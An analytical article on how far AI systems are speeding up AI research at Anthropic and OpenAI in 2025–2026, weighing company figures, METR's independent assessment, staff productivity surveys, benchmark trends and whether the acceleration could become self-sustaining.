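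When OpenAI updated its rating system in April 2025, it defined High as help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, Critical, required either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. By those definitions, a High model can do a lot of useful research work, but the rating doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

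Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude still did this work under human supervision. The figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overlook the same mistakes as Claude if they share its blind spots.

Even if the figure of 26 per cent is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude finished its share instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would be about 35 per cent faster. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. In one extrapolation from Anthropic's data, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is as easy to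 hand over as the first 26 per cent, but companies presumably start with the work AI does best.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The news site Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the agent tasks lasting four to eight hours that were counted as successful.

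In an independent test from July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The work was unpublished, so the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. They did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. But the result fits with OpenAI's figures, which also suggest that agents can do much of the labour but still need people to make the research good.

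Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Tom's Hardware lists other figures from the same announcement and notes that nobody has audited them. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest programming tasks had risen 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent. On a test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

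Together, these figures are good evidence that AI does much of the work at both companies, especially the programming. They are weaker evidence of how much AI contributes to choosing research questions and judging results, which is harder to count.

### From more code to faster researchers

In July METR (2026) worked out what eight times as much code would imply for a researcher's total output. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, one standard economic formula gives

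8^0.5 = 2.83

so total output nearly triples. Every formula METR tried gave more than a doubling, even without any help from AI on tasks other than coding.

METR assumed that each line of code was as good as before and no wordier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures how much code is written, not how good it is. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase is fourfold and the formula gives 2. If coding originally took 30 per cent of a researcher's time, the formula gives 1.87 for an eightfold increase.

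Research as a whole would speed up by less than any of these figures, because experiments also need computing power.

Researchers' own estimates are much higher. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model in October 2026 reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The numbers came from interviews and informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company.

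In a review published in May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It describes that as very unlikely.

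People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers used AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and worked without it on others. They took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

METR (2026) thinks AI probably does speed developers up now, but its later experiment provides only weak evidence of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The timing problem will get worse as agents improve, because working with several of them is becoming a normal way to program.

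### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's more recent *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, avoids some of these problems by measuring the models a company produces instead of the productivity of its staff. METR's researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they do give it access to their models.

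The investigation went much deeper than any outside test. According to the long extracts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), METR received test scores for unreleased models and data on training, staff numbers and spending on agents. It also held about 15 interviews with important staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

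METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's combined benchmark score (the ECI). Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement is more cautious. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

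METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though Infobae stresses how uncertain that number is. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The 80 per cent refers to the acceleration, not to Anthropic's progress as a whole. If the pace doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, so AI on its own would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. The following table applies the same simple division to METR's wider range:

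| Pace compared with before October 2025 | AI's effect alone, if it caused half of the acceleration | AI's effect alone, if it caused 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |

So METR's conclusions are compatible with anything from a modest boost to a very large one.

Outsiders can't do much to narrow this range, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than it should for such an important question. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies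 go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public unable to check the most important number in the report.

The published part has weaknesses too. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration. But METR may have underestimated the change, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes understated how much a new model matters in practice.

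A few models also have a large influence on the result. Before the current acceleration was clear, Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its models and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, was only about one point above it. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still see a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. He thinks the unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October 2026, rule that out.

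### Anthropic's lower figures

Anthropic had published lower estimates earlier in the year. In August, Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

The private version of the same document was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the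 public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reported a speed-up of at least 1.5. Its card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer, unreleased models.

These estimates conflict less than they appear to. METR's 1.9 is consistent with "at least 1.5". The August statement was about the effect of AI alone, whereas METR's figure includes every cause of faster progress. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, its own effect was about 1.7, which fits "not yet by a factor of 2". The comparison is inexact because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025. None of the figures establishes a sustained doubling, since METR's confidence interval starts at 1.5 and the faster pace has lasted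 only about a year.

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for how much AI accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, based on the November report and the policy, that Anthropic has probably also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that the company would report on where it stands.

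### What public measurements show

A near doubling of the pace of AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause, because one happened before AI did much research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. The length of task that models could complete in METR's tests also began to grow 40 per cent faster that year. Both changes came at roughly the time when companies started to rely on reinforcement learning and to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People had sped up progress by finding a better way to train models.

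The same could have happened inside Anthropic in late 2025. Even if faster growth in computing power is ruled out, new training methods, better data and more staff remain possible causes, and people would deserve some of the credit for these. METR had data on many of these inputs and still thinks AI is the main cause, which is some evidence that it is. The benchmark scores alone are much weaker evidence.

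Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compared several explanations for the 2024 acceleration using three measures of ability. The best fit had separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration.

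Public scores from the past year look much steadier than METR's. The best ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. So the best publicly available models improved only slightly faster than before, over roughly the same period in which Anthropic's internal pace nearly doubled.

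Anthropic might have sped up while other companies did not, perhaps partly by catching up with them. Or other companies might also have much better unreleased models. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

Revenue figures for the whole industry can overstate acceleration. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased, even without any acceleration at either company.

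Naam, the technology forecaster who doubts that an explosion has begun, pointed out in September that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks looked flat. That is a good reason not to treat rising benchmark scores as proof of better research. METR's later report doesn't settle this concern, because the AECI also measures well-specified tasks, and at a company other than OpenAI. But the report does weaken any broader claim that nothing unusual is happening. Before the investigation, even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

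There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic and on well-specified tasks, although the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence is much weaker for the industry as a whole and for work that is hard to grade.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Naam's other main objection was that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. METR's report allows a rough check. If Anthropic's old rate was about 13.6 AECI points a year, 1.9 times that is about 26 points. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about 15 per cent more research productivity per ECI point compounds to a 38-fold increase over 26 points. Smaller increases over the year would give:

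| Rise in research productivity over the year | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 2.3% |
| 4 times | 5.5% |
| 12 times | 10% |
| 38 times | 15% |

If productivity rose by 80 per cent, as the pace did in METR's central case, the loop has roughly a sixth of the strength it needs, which is within Naam's range. Productivity may have risen by more, because research gets harder and extra effort brings less than proportional progress. But even the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would not be enough.

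This calculation is uncertain because the 15 per cent threshold is rough, a point on Anthropic's index may not be worth exactly the same as a point on Epoch's, and a yearly average could hide a stronger recent effect. Still, it shows how a company could double its pace with AI and remain well below the point at which the acceleration sustains itself.

METR's main finding can't settle the matter directly, because Anthropic did not hold its other inputs fixed. Its training computing power kept growing, although that growth didn't speed up. If the growth stopped, progress might slow even with AI's help.

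The data are also too limited to distinguish a one-time change from the start of a runaway process. If AI has permanently doubled the pace, Anthropic should gain about 26 points in each of the next two years. Anthropic might instead gain 40 points and then 60 if each acceleration leads to another. Both paths are consistent with the data so far, which show a single increase in the growth rate in late 2025. METR's remark that some growth rates have risen further favours the second path, but Anthropic's redactions make it impossible to judge by how much.

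METR looked for obstacles that could slow progress over the next 12 months, including limits on improving algorithms, on computing power for training and experiments, and on data. It saw no evidence of significant ones, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether the bottlenecks sceptics predict are already slowing progress, but it is weak evidence that they won't do so later. METR changed its view of the obstacles several times as it received more information, and is not confident in its current one. Anthropic also redacted the analysis.

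People are still central to AI research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, not by working autonomously. There were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully autonomous self-improvement less than a year away, and that the acceleration is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The extrapolation could be right, but only if AI takes over the parts of research where agents have done worst, such as producing results that experts accept.

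The abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from 20 November based on tests of public models. If the tests stop registering improvements, a self-sustaining acceleration could begin without showing up in the scores.

Researchers disagreed about this last step before the latest results. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at universities, such as Stanford and Princeton. They asked how AI might automate AI research, what would follow and how governments or companies should respond. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI agents to develop gradually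 from assistants into autonomous developers, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards, with academics more doubtful of explosive growth.

A sample of 25 can't represent the whole field, and because the interviews took place in 2025, we don't know how the same people would read METR's report. But 17 of them expected companies or governments to keep more of their best research systems for internal use, and that prediction has held up well. Anthropic's unreleased models fit that description, and METR's estimate of the acceleration would have been lower without them.
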